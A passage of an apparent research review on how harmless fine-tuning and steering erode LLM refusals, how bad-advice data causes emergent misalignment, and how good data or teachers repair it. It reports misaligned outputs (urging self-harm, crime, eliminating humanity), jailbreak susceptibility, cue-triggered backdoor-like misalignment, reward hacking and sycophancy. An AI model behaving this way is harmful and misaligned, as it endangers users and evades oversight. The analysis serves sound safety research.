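Here ε is a small number, and λ and γ are positive. Under these conditions, the movement inside M, weighted by how sensitive each direction is, comes to at least (γ/2)t² − εt, apart from terms of order t³. Because the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, Springer and colleagues conclude that

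Δu = Ω(λγ²t⁴),

meaning that the loss grows at least in proportion to λγ²t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply the loss by sixteen. A model could look safe for a while and then deteriorate quickly, without any sudden event inside it.

The mechanism is more convincing than the exact rate. The bound on movement is uninformative until t exceeds about 2ε/γ, and the formula for the loss leaves out an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. The experiments didn't measure the rate or the bend, which would take too much computing. They confirmed, on two small models, that safety is concentrated in a few directions, and measured to what extent the actual weight changes lay in those directions. This score mostly separated the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't when the researchers retrained all the weights, but not when they used adapters.

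Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but that is true only if the third condition holds. In their own experiments, adapter training on mathematics barely changed the harmfulness score of Llama 3.2 3B, which went from 1.11 to 1.10 on a scale from 1 to 5. The same data raised Qwen3 1.7B from 1.24 to 3.63. Both results fit the theory if γ is negligible for Llama and large for Qwen, but until somebody measures γ, this explanation only restates the results.

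### A broken route to refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* gives a rival explanation. In pretraining, a model learns to recognise harmful content, and safety training then connects that recognition to refusal. Harmless fine-tuning breaks this connection, but the model still recognises harmful content.

Retraining all the weights on 100 everyday examples raised the share of harmful answers from 6% to 75% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 69 to 55, so some of its rise in harmful answers may have come from general damage to the model. Qwen's result is clearer evidence of a specific loss of safety, because its knowledge score dropped only from 74 to 70.

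The two accounts agree that picking harmless-looking data gives little protection. *When Safety Routing Breaks* fine-tuned Llama on the examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and the model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. The accounts disagree about where the fragility comes from. Springer and colleagues' explanation requires the sensitive directions to be steep in the original safe model. *When Safety Routing Breaks* found that safety training had flattened them by a factor of roughly a hundred in most layers, and that harmless fine-tuning then made them steeper again near the output. The steepness increased elevenfold in the last layer, while a similar measure on science questions increased 1.2-fold.

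When the researchers decoded the fine-tuned model's intermediate layers, words of refusal still gained strength as a harmful request passed through, but words of compliance rose earlier and overtook them. Replacing the activations after the final layer with the safe model's restored 97% of the preference for refusal. But those activations determine the first word of the answer, so swapping them would restore most of the preference no matter where in the model the fault arose. Cao and colleagues compared many more models and found that those with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

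Their study nevertheless gives the best support for the broader idea that recognition of harmful requests survives fine-tuning. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the original models' activations, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned models. At the last word of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request at least 97% as well as before in every model, including one that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Just before the answer began, the median separation was 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held.

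At that second point, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, which had not moved. The harmful requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest. *DataShield* (2026) likewise found that models could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones after harmless fine-tuning, and attributed the loss of safety to a stronger tendency to comply.

Some of what the models lost may have been needless caution. In the original models, the probe applied just before the answer flagged nearly all harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of harmless requests written to look harmful. It seems to track a model's tendency to refuse, whether or not the request is harmful.

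### Random directions and helpful ones

Fine-tuning data always teaches something, so random noise is a better test of what happens when nobody pushes a model toward a particular trait. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models in random directions. Before steering, the models complied with none of 100 harmful requests. Random steering raised the compliance rate to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over all the requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A general breakdown alone doesn't explain the increase, because the researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, and Llama lost less than one point on general knowledge at the steering strength they used. Steering toward harmless concepts, such as brand identity, raised compliance about as much as random steering.

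This is weaker evidence that models fall towards harm when disturbed than it sounds, because a model that starts out complying with no harmful requests can only get worse. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever a harmfulness score ⟨w, h⟩ passes a threshold, where h is its activations and w is the direction that represents harmfulness. Steering by αv changes the score by α⟨w, v⟩. For a random v, this change is as likely to be positive as negative, so half of all random directions should make the model more inclined to refuse. If the model already refuses every harmful request, its refusal rate on those requests can't show this effect. The effect would appear only as extra refusals of harmless requests, or in a model that started with an intermediate refusal rate.

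The mechanism is probably more complicated, because the directions that did the most damage were almost unrelated to the known refusal direction. Still, the experiment shows that refusals are easy to disturb. It doesn't show that disturbance pushes models toward harm more than away from it.

The simplified model comes from *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026), which studied steering that developers might use to make a model more useful. Steering Llama 3 8B to be more compliant, with a direction drawn entirely from harmless requests, raised harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. That direction is essentially the refusal direction with its sign reversed, so the increase is not very surprising. More surprisingly, steering Llama 2 7B to answer in JSON, a format for structured data, raised harmful answers from zero to 11.5%.

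Xiong and colleagues trace much of the effect to the first few words of the response. A refusal normally opens with an apology, and if steering makes a different opening more likely, the model tends to continue from that opening rather than refuse. *Steering Externalities* also reports weaker safety after steering for truthfulness or better reasoning, so steering towards one desirable trait can weaken another. Including harmful requests in the data used to compute the steering direction reduced this side effect.

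Ordinary tests can miss this kind of damage. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general abilities and still refused plainly harmful requests, but they became much more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a harmful request. Even steering methods designed to protect proper refusals had this effect.

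Steering can also make a model safer by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that some directions made attacks less successful, although steering one Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised harmful answers from 4% to 42%. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, November 2026) found larger improvements. Preventative steering adds the direction for a bad trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The added direction supplies the trait, so training should build less of it into the weights. When used against hallucination (making things up), this method cut harmful answers from 61% to 22% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 72% to 4% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 91% to 6% in Qwen 2.5 14B. It had much less effect on hallucination itself.

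These models had a lot of room to improve, apparently because of the fine-tuning. Before any steering, versions trained on hallucinated answers gave far more harmful answers than versions trained on sycophantic ones, which tell users what they want to hear. Preventative steering may therefore have kept the training data from weakening refusals without adding any safety. When it was used against sycophancy, its effects were small and their direction varied between tests. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so these small effects could be noise.

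### Drift towards harm, or loss of a special behaviour

After a model has been through safety training, changes not aimed at safety weaken its refusals more often than they strengthen them. This asymmetry matters to anyone who customises a model. It could mean that models have an underlying tendency towards harm, or that refusal is a specialised exception to their general habit of answering and fades when training stops reinforcing it.

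The theory of Springer and colleagues supports only the second reading. It assumes that the original model is already ideal on safety, so every change counts as a loss. The expression ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ has the same value for a change and its opposite, so a change that made the model absurdly cautious would also count as a loss. The same mathematics would predict that harmfulness is fragile in a model trained to be harmful, if harmful answers were taken as the ideal.

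The probe results support the same conclusion. In these experiments, the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but they answered more of what users asked for. That can be just as dangerous in practice, but it is a narrower change than a drift towards harm, which might be expected to make a model lose that distinction or start proposing harmful things unasked.

Safety training pushes refusals to one end of a scale, but it doesn't do this to political opinions, which leaves them room to move in either direction. In *SteeringSafety*, a 2026 benchmark of steering's side effects, steering against hallucination moved one model's political views 21% to the right and another's 19% to the left.

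Some evidence suggests that safety is unusually fragile, even compared with other specialised behaviours. *When Safety Routing Breaks* also trained models on science questions and then on the same 100 everyday examples. Accuracy fell from 91% to 77% in Llama and from 96% to 91% in Qwen, much less than refusals did. But every everyday example shows the model answering a request, while none contradicts a fact about science. A fairer comparison would use a harmless habit that the new data contradicts, such as ending every answer with a question. If that habit faded as quickly as refusals, the moral content of refusals would have little to do with their fragility.

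How much the weights change also matters. With low-rank adapters, which limit the change, the same 100 everyday examples made both models slightly safer. Harmful answers fell from 6.2% to 2.4% in Llama and from 7.3% to 4.5% in Qwen. After 5,000 examples, they had risen to 45% in Llama and 9% in Qwen. A steady pull towards harm would not obviously produce an improvement first. Harmless data can also repair models that bad training has misaligned, as one would expect if fine-tuning gradually removes whatever special behaviour earlier training added, good or bad.

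## Training on bad advice compared with training on good advice

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence to make quick money and argued for getting rid of humanity. Their paper was the first to report this effect, called emergent misalignment, and a version of it appeared in *Nature* in January 2026.

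According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, so writing flawed code is not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on giving flawed code to someone who expects it to work.

### Correct and incorrect answers in nine fields

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the comparison of good and bad data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They covered code and eight other fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each of the eight, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions, and the team collected correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each question. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as advice never to see a doctor.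 For code, they used correct and insecure answers to the original requests. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on each dataset separately, three times with different random seeds.

The researchers tested for broad misalignment with 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues. Some asked for advice, such as how to make money quickly, and others asked what the model would do as ruler of the world. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but a wish for more power alone didn't count. They replaced incoherent answers with new samples and checked high-scoring answers by hand.

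Every incorrect dataset produced broad misalignment, and no correct one did. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice told a user who needed money to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit cash. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, perhaps because obvious errors led models to give more absurd answers, which the grader treated as incoherent. Insecure code caused less misalignment than bad advice did.

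### Why correct answers changed so little

The models trained on correct answers scored exactly 0% on the misalignment test. This is the best possible score, so the test couldn't detect whether good advice made GPT-4o kinder or more honest.

The correct answers also had little to teach. GPT-4o apparently wrote them itself, so they were probably close to what it would have answered anyway. If training answers a to a question u come from the model's own distribution p(a | u), the expected gradient is exactly zero:

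Σₐ p(a | u) ∇ log p(a | u) = ∇ Σₐ p(a | u) = ∇ 1 = 0.

Here ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the weights. The match wasn't perfect, since the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to answer correctly, but the correct data almost certainly changed the weights much less than the incorrect data did. Although the two kinds of dataset had the same questions and the same number of examples, the incorrect data required a large change in behaviour, while the correct data required almost none.

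Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of 6,000 answers that mixed good and bad ones. They found mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but in code, this took 75%. A minority of bad answers could therefore outweigh a majority of good ones in health, but apparently not in code.

Training on good answers written by people can also make models worse. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, paired chemistry questions from a public forum with either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer. Training on either set caused broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more. Wang and colleagues also saw misaligned answers after training on harmless human-written data, but the rate fell below 1% once they excluded models that were too often incoherent. Having GPT-4o lightly reword the human answers reduced both misalignment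 and incoherence. Much of the harm may therefore come from training a model on writing unlike its own, whatever the quality of the advice.

Human mistakes also did much less damage than deliberately wrong answers in the OpenAI experiments. Flawed human datasets caused only slightly more misalignment than good ones, and not consistently. The large effect of bad advice may depend on training with thousands of answers that are all deliberately wrong, which ordinary data rarely contains.

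### Models without safety training

Refusals can fade after unrelated fine-tuning, but a similar loss of safety training can't be the main cause of emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had been through post-training without the examples of refusal, on incorrect answers. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had almost no safety training to lose. Safety training also gave the ordinary version no clear protection.

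The helpful-only model also had a little room to improve, since 7% of its answers were misaligned at the start. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had described ordinary problems, and most of the rest were unrequested insults or reckless instructions. Training on good datasets lowered the misalignment score or left it about the same. Harmless human-written data and examples of cheating on programming tests sometimes raised it. It rose to as much as three times its original level, but only in areas where the model already behaved badly. A fall from 7% to 2% would have been as large, in log-odds, as the worst of these increases.

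Safety training mattered more in reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and a helpful-only version without safety training in four fields. One grader rewarded accurate answers and another rewarded inaccurate ones. Rewarding inaccuracy caused significant misalignment in many of the fields, and the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary one. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. A model with safety training presumably produces fewer malicious answers for the grader to reward.

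This comparison is better matched in one respect, because both graders give only a single number as a reward and neither supplies the text of an answer. Misalignment still appeared, which the team takes as a sign that it is "easy to specify" and may already exist in the model in some form. But the grader that rewarded accuracy probably gave the model little to learn from, because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between answers, and a model that is usually accurate gets nearly the same reward each time.

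### The toxic persona

To find out what bad advice changes inside a model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a small number of features drawn from a very large set. Theirs had 2.1 million features, with 64 active at a time, and they trained it on the pretrained version of GPT-4o. They searched these features in four steps:

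1. They measured how much each feature's average activation on the test prompts rose after training on bad answers.
2. They took 1,000 features with large rises and steered the ordinary GPT-4o toward each one.
3. For the 40 that caused the most misalignment, they found the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less.
4. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly under this limit.

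The most powerful feature was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chatbot conversations, it was strongly active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character without rules. Steering the original GPT-4o toward it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain. Steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment, again with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. Across the models in the main comparison, the rise in this feature's activation alone perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

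Steering therefore worked in both directions, but the upward push began with a well-behaved model, while the downward push began with models that bad training had already damaged. The search also favoured harmful features because it ranked features by how much they rose after bad training, so it could easily have missed a feature that makes a good model better.

The toxic persona feature began to rise when only 5% of the training answers were wrong and the misalignment score was still 0%, so the models were changing before the behavioural test could detect it. An internal measure might also show improvements in a model that already has a perfect score.

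The team also tested why bad advice strengthens this feature. They steered the original model toward the toxic persona and measured its average loss, −log p(answer), on each dataset. Steering lowered the loss on every dataset of incorrect advice, so strengthening the persona alone makes the bad answers more likely. It raised the loss on almost all the correct datasets. Strengthening the persona therefore doesn't help the model fit those datasets, but weakening it may not help much either. If the persona is barely active in the original model, the loss may already be close to the lowest that changing the persona's strength can achieve.

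Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters likely to give it, along with their other habits. Researchers at Anthropic later developed a broader account of this kind, the persona selection model.

### General and narrow solutions

A model trained on bad car-maintenance answers can fit them by becoming harmful only about cars or by becoming harmful in general. Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that the general solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues summarise the argument as resting on measures of efficiency and stability. In the usual sense of these terms, an efficient solution fits the data with a smaller change to the weights, and a stable one still fits when the weights are disturbed. The narrow solution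 has to separate cars from everything else, which plausibly takes a larger and more easily disrupted change.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for narrower solutions by training one Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 different schedules for changing the learning rate (the size of each training step) over time. No schedule produced a model that fitted the training data as well as another schedule's model but behaved meaningfully better. On tests with at least 200 questions, the largest such advantage was about four points out of 100. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because every training run minimised the same loss, which did not penalise changes in behaviour outside finance.

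The same argument applies to good behaviour, since being helpful in general should also be simpler than being helpful only about cars. But a finished assistant is already helpful in general, so training it on good advice requires almost no change. If a model starts out broadly bad, the argument predicts that training it on good advice in one area will improve its behaviour in others. The OpenAI team's repair experiment is consistent with this prediction, since 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Research on emergent alignment tests the same prediction in models that start out unsafe.

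Even if both kinds of behaviour spread, they need not spread equally fast. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts a model between two characters, a helpful one that gives bad advice 2% of the time and a malicious one that gives it 50% of the time. If training worked like Bayesian updating, each bad answer would multiply the odds of the malicious character by 25 (50% divided by 2%), while each good answer would multiply the odds of the helpful one by only about two (98% divided by 50%). Almost five good answers would be needed to offset one bad one, so training would favour the malicious character once bad answers made up more than about 17% of the data.

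These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits several of the findings. A helpful character has a reason to write insecure code when the purpose is educational, so the code is no longer evidence of malice. Well-meaning programmers also write insecure code by accident, which may be why causing misalignment took a larger share of bad answers for code than for health.

On this account, training on bad advice changes a model more than training on good advice because bad advice is stronger evidence of the adviser's character. Correct advice is weaker evidence because a villain can also explain correctly how to change a tyre. Good answers that a villain would be unlikely to give, such as admitting a serious mistake, might therefore change a model's character much faster than correct advice does. The experiments with paired advice didn't test this.

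### Similarity to the training data

Other researchers doubt that emergent misalignment has much to do with characters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation, which weakens as prompts become less like the training data. They measured the distance of a prompt x from a training set as

d(x) = 1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the model's activation on the prompt before the harmful fine-tuning, μ is the average activation on the training prompts, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two. They then scored how evil the fine-tuned models' answers were to 822 real user prompts that leave room for an evil answer. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07.

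Those figures make the relationship look tighter than it is for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged evilness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation, though many other layers showed the same pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues got a compatible result with a different method. Test prompts whose activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts also changed in more similar ways during fine-tuning.

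The form of the data also mattered. Li and colleagues compared the same material written as advice and as code, and the code version caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. This may help explain why insecure code had a weaker effect than bad advice in the OpenAI experiments, because most of the test prompts look more like requests for advice.

Their results also conflict with *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, in which Soligo, Turner and colleagues reported that models misaligned by different datasets share nearly the same internal direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. A method that improves one misaligned model can also make another worse. Removing a model's own misalignment direction cut misaligned answers from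 4.5% to 1.3% in the medical version of Olmo, but removing the direction from the insecure-code version raised them to 15.3%.

The argument against the persona explanation is less convincing. Li and colleagues reason that a model with a generally evil character should be evil at any distance from the training data. When they gave four models an evil system prompt, the correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after harmful fine-tuning. But the models varied widely. With the evil prompt, the correlation was −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after fine-tuning, and +0.69 in Gemma 3. Also, if fine-tuning only partly brings out an evil character, that character might appear most strongly on prompts that resemble the training data.

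If the spread of bad behaviour depends on similarity, the spread of good behaviour should too. Li and colleagues trained only on harmful or odd data, so their results can't show whether good behaviour spreads as far as bad.

### Thirteen harmful datasets and their counterparts

The paired datasets of Domingues and colleagues come closer to answering that. Their benchmark measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately in eight open models, and a few of the behaviours were common enough at the start to leave room for improvement. The table gives starting rates averaged across the eight models. Each shift is the change in a model's rate divided by the most that rate could have risen, and a negative shift is an improvement.

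| Behaviour | Rate before training | Shift after harmful data | Shift after harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 54% | +0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 29% | +0.254 | +0.029 |
| Sycophancy | 23% | +0.127 | 0.000 |
| Discrimination | 9% | +0.236 | −0.007 |
| Dangerous content | 6% | +0.175 | −0.016 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 6% | +0.042 | −0.021 |
| Abusive content | 1% | +0.213 | −0.001 |
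| Hostility to humans or human oversight | 0.1% | +0.232 | +0.002 |

The average shift was +0.233 after training on harmful data and −0.023 after training on harmless data. The starting rates of abusive content and hostility were already close to zero, so these results can't show how much good data could reduce them. The models had considerable room to improve on hallucination and sycophancy but didn't. Correct answers about cars or careers may not supply the facts that a model gets wrong elsewhere, or teach it to resist a user who is mistaken.

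Deception is the most useful case because the models began near the middle of the scale, with room to move either way. Harmful data raised deception by about 21 percentage points on average, and harmless data lowered it by roughly five. In log-odds, these shifts are about +0.9 and −0.2, so the harmful data had around four times the effect. A lack of room to move can't explain that difference, and general damage to the models probably doesn't either, since the harmful and harmless versions differed by only 1.5 points on tests of ability.

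Harmful data didn't affect every model. Ministral 3 14B had an average shift of 0.565, while Gemma 4 31B had 0.079 and Qwen3.8 27B had 0.001. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 were the newest models in the study, but their age may not explain their small shifts. Most of Qwen3.8's layers use a different architecture, and the adapters couldn't change the part of those layers that passes information between words. Gemma 4 became much more deceptive but barely changed on most other behaviours.

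Training on harmless data sometimes caused an undesirable shift too. Ministral shifted by +0.275 after training on secure code, three times the shift from any other harmless dataset. The secure code was also the only harmless dataset that didn't reuse the questions from its harmful counterpart, so Domingues and colleagues suspect that training on any kind of code caused part of the change.

The fourfold difference for deception is the best evidence in these experiments that bad data changes models more than good data does. But it comes from one training run per model and dataset, and most of the datasets weren't about honesty. The harmless answers may also have been closer to what the models would have written anyway. In that case, part of the difference would arise because the harmless answers left the models less to learn. A fairer test would use good and bad answers that the starting model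 was equally unlikely to write.

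## How much it takes to repair a misaligned model

A misaligned model is a good test of what good data can do, because it has room to improve and correct answers are no longer just what it would have written anyway. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. (The paper gives the amount of data as 120 examples in one place and 200 in another.) Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned.

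The 6,000 figure is the size of the harmful dataset. The team didn't look for the smallest amount that would misalign the model, so the results don't establish that repair takes about a fortieth of the data that damage does. The repair was also less complete than the main score suggests. On a wider set of tests, every harmful behaviour became rarer, but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original area undoes more of the harmful fine-tuning, while good data from elsewhere mainly stops the bad behaviour from spreading.

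### The effect of answer length

Rao and colleagues tested whether repair is this quick and whether it changes how a model responds to later harmful training. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B in three phases on 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Some runs went from risky answers to safe ones and back to risky, and others from safe to risky and back to safe. Every 25 steps, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model to each of eight harmless questions.

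Misalignment rose sharply in the first bad phase, then dropped steeply after only 40 good examples. It hardly rose again in the second bad phase, so the good phase seemed to have made the model resistant. The researchers then noticed that the safe answers, which GPT-4o had written for the experiment, were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

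A likely reason is that longer answers contain more words to learn from, so the good phase contained more training than the bad phase even though both had the same number of examples. According to the paper's abstract, the rapid repair itself also largely disappeared after this correction. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion, because the model still realigned after the correction and what changed was that misalignment returned in the last phase. The loss of immunity is better established than any particular speed of repair. All of these results come from one model and eight questions.

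Rao and colleagues also found that the gradient norm ‖∇L‖, which measures how strongly the training data would change the weights, was lower in the good phase than in the bad ones. They read this as a sign that the model may resist misalignment, so that harmful training needs larger updates, and that it returns to good behaviour more easily.

The gradient norm alone can't establish that. In plain gradient descent with a small step size η, one step changes the weights by −η∇L and lowers the loss by about η‖∇L‖². A small norm therefore means the loss falls slowly, either because the model already fits the data well or because the loss is flat at that point. The first is more likely here, since an assistant would probably give GPT-4o's safe answers a fairly high probability even after some bad training. Long answers can also lower the norm, because averaging over more words evens out the effects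 of individual words. The lower norms are consistent with the idea that good data require a smaller change to this model, but they don't measure how many examples a repair needs or how long it lasts.

The misaligned models showed little extra harm on a standard test of dangerous requests. Instead, they gave harmful answers to innocent questions, so repairing them is different from restoring a model's refusals of dangerous requests.

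### Good answers from almost any area

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison of damage and repair in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make twelve areas. For each area they wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with a good answer and a harmful one. They misaligned three open models by training them on the harmful answers from each area separately, then trained every misaligned version on the good answers from each of the twelve areas, giving 144 repairs per model. Damage and repair used the same number of examples and the same training settings, so this is one of the better matched comparisons available.

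The good behaviour spread much more evenly than the bad. A model that had learned to give harmful answers while tutoring was usually more harmful on other tutoring prompts, whatever their subject, than on other tasks. Good answers from most areas brought misalignment close to zero on 240 new prompts covering 29 subjects, regardless of which area had caused it, so someone repairing such a model wouldn't need to know what had gone wrong.

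Some of this contrast comes from the percentage scale, which makes repairs that end near zero look more alike than they are. The researchers also measured each repair only after all 4,100 examples, by which point a slow repair could have caught up with a fast one. The test prompts probably also explain some of the unevenness in the bad direction. A request to summarise a passage leaves little room for an answer that is both coherent and harmful, and Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that left more room for such answers.

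The main result holds despite these qualifications. After harmful training in one area, about half of Llama 3.1 8B's answers across the twelve areas were misaligned. Good training in one area was usually enough to bring the misalignment rate near zero on a broad test. If good traits were generally harder to induce than bad ones, matched training should have produced the opposite pattern.

However, all three models had been through safety training before they were misaligned, so the good data may mostly have revived what they had learned earlier. An artificial experiment in the same paper shows that a short round of training can overturn a much longer one, even when neither behaviour is better than the other. Askin and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on sequences of symbols. Each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence, and pretraining included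 both.

The researchers arbitrarily called one answer "aligned" and trained the model to give it, using nearly 100,000 examples (3,000 steps of 32). The model then gave that answer at least 88% of the time in every subject area. Training on another 160 examples (ten steps of 16), all from one subject area, reversed this for the task in those examples. The model gave the other answer 84% to 93% of the time on that task, even in subject areas the examples didn't cover. The "asymmetry in investment" that Qi and colleagues noticed in 2023 can therefore appear even when neither answer is morally better.

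### Good and bad teachers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's traits even when those outputs look harmless, an effect that researchers call subliminal learning. Askin and colleagues used it to push models in both directions, with three methods:

1. The student imitates answers that the teacher has written.
2. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, by minimising KL(π_T ‖ π_S) at each point in the teacher's answers. Here π_T is the teacher's distribution and π_S the student's.
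3. The student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. Training minimises the average of log π_S(x) − log π_T(x) over the student's answers x, so it discourages answers that the teacher finds unlikely.

In one set of experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the misaligned teacher models gave harmful answers 83.3% of the time. The student models' rate rose from 6.7% to 57.6% through imitation, 67.2% through scoring and 71.5% through matching, closing about 66% to 85% of the gap with their teachers.

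Good teachers were more effective than harmful ones. When the researchers used the original, undamaged model to teach misaligned students, the matching method reduced misaligned answers from 75.3% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 70.1% to 0.6% in Qwen3 14B. The other two methods also brought students close to the original model's level. The results for good and harmful teachers cover slightly different mixes of subjects, so small differences between them mean little.

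In principle this comparison is closely matched, because teacher and student differ by the same harmful fine-tuning in both directions and only their roles change. But Askin and colleagues filtered only the misaligned teachers' answers, using another model to remove any that were incoherent or insufficiently aligned before training students on them. The students of misaligned teachers were therefore trained on less misaligned answers than their teachers had produced, which the researchers name as a likely reason why those students fell short.

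The filter can't explain the whole gap, because the scoring method uses no answers from the teacher and its students fell short too. The researchers also tried filtering the students' own answers during this training, which removed 15% to 20% of them. Across all twelve areas, Llama students ended at 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it, while their teachers averaged 52.1%. The training wasn't too short either, since misalignment had stopped rising by the end. The harmful direction also had an advantage in the main comparison, because the researchers tried six learning rates for it and reported the best, but used only one for the repairs.

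The filter might matter more for imitation and matching, because there it removed the teacher's own harmful answers. An unfiltered run would show whether it does, but students imitating openly harmful answers would no longer be learning subliminally. Askin and colleagues suggest two other causes. The models' extensive safety training may make good behaviour easier to restore, and the harmless prompts they used may convey good behaviour better than bad.

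Other experiments also suggest that the choice of text matters. When bad teachers passed on their traits through mathematics problems, the students' misalignment reached only 24.5% to 31.8%, even with more than six times as many answers. The teacher mattered even more than the text. Askin and colleagues took 800 of the harmful examples that had originally misaligned the students and trained the students to match a good teacher's probabilities on them. Misalignment fell from 75.3% to 3.3% in Llama and from 70.1% to 0.4% in Qwen3. Harmful text can therefore be used to repair a model, as long as a well-behaved model supplies the probabilities.

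### Repair without good examples

If misaligned models generally tended to return to good behaviour, they might recover without being shown good answers. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests something close to this by misaligning models and then training them to behave more consistently, using labels that the training methods generate automatically.

The results depended on the kind of misbehaviour. Two of the methods reduced emergent misalignment in about three quarters of the runs, and two reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in 80%. But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, reducing it in only 12% to 42% of runs.

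A simple explanation is that training for consistency strengthens whatever a model already does most of the time. Emergently misaligned models often still answer most questions well, so the training would reinforce their good answers. A model that has learned to flatter its users may do so on most relevant questions, in which case the training would reinforce the flattery. Whatever the cause, the sycophancy results are evidence against the idea that models always tend to return to good behaviour.

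### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Most of these repairs look successful on standard questions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested repaired models on questions that resemble the original harmful data. They misaligned GPT-4o by training it on insecure code, then trained it on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat examples. After training on all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it did so ten times as often when the researchers added an instruction to format each answer as a piece of Python code.

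The higher rate, though ten times the other, was only 0.41%, or roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and most of the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction, so some damage remained, but the repair had removed nearly all of it, even with the cue present.

Mixing good data with bad worked much worse than training on good data afterwards. When insecure code made up a fifth of a mixed dataset, GPT-4o again looked well behaved on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the coding instruction was included. The model can fit such a dataset by behaving badly around code and well elsewhere. Training on good data afterwards doesn't encourage this split, which may be why much less misalignment remained.

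In earlier work, training on insecure code seemed harmless when the users in the training examples asked for the code for teaching purposes. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test prompts included a cue about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

### Hidden behaviours that survive safety training

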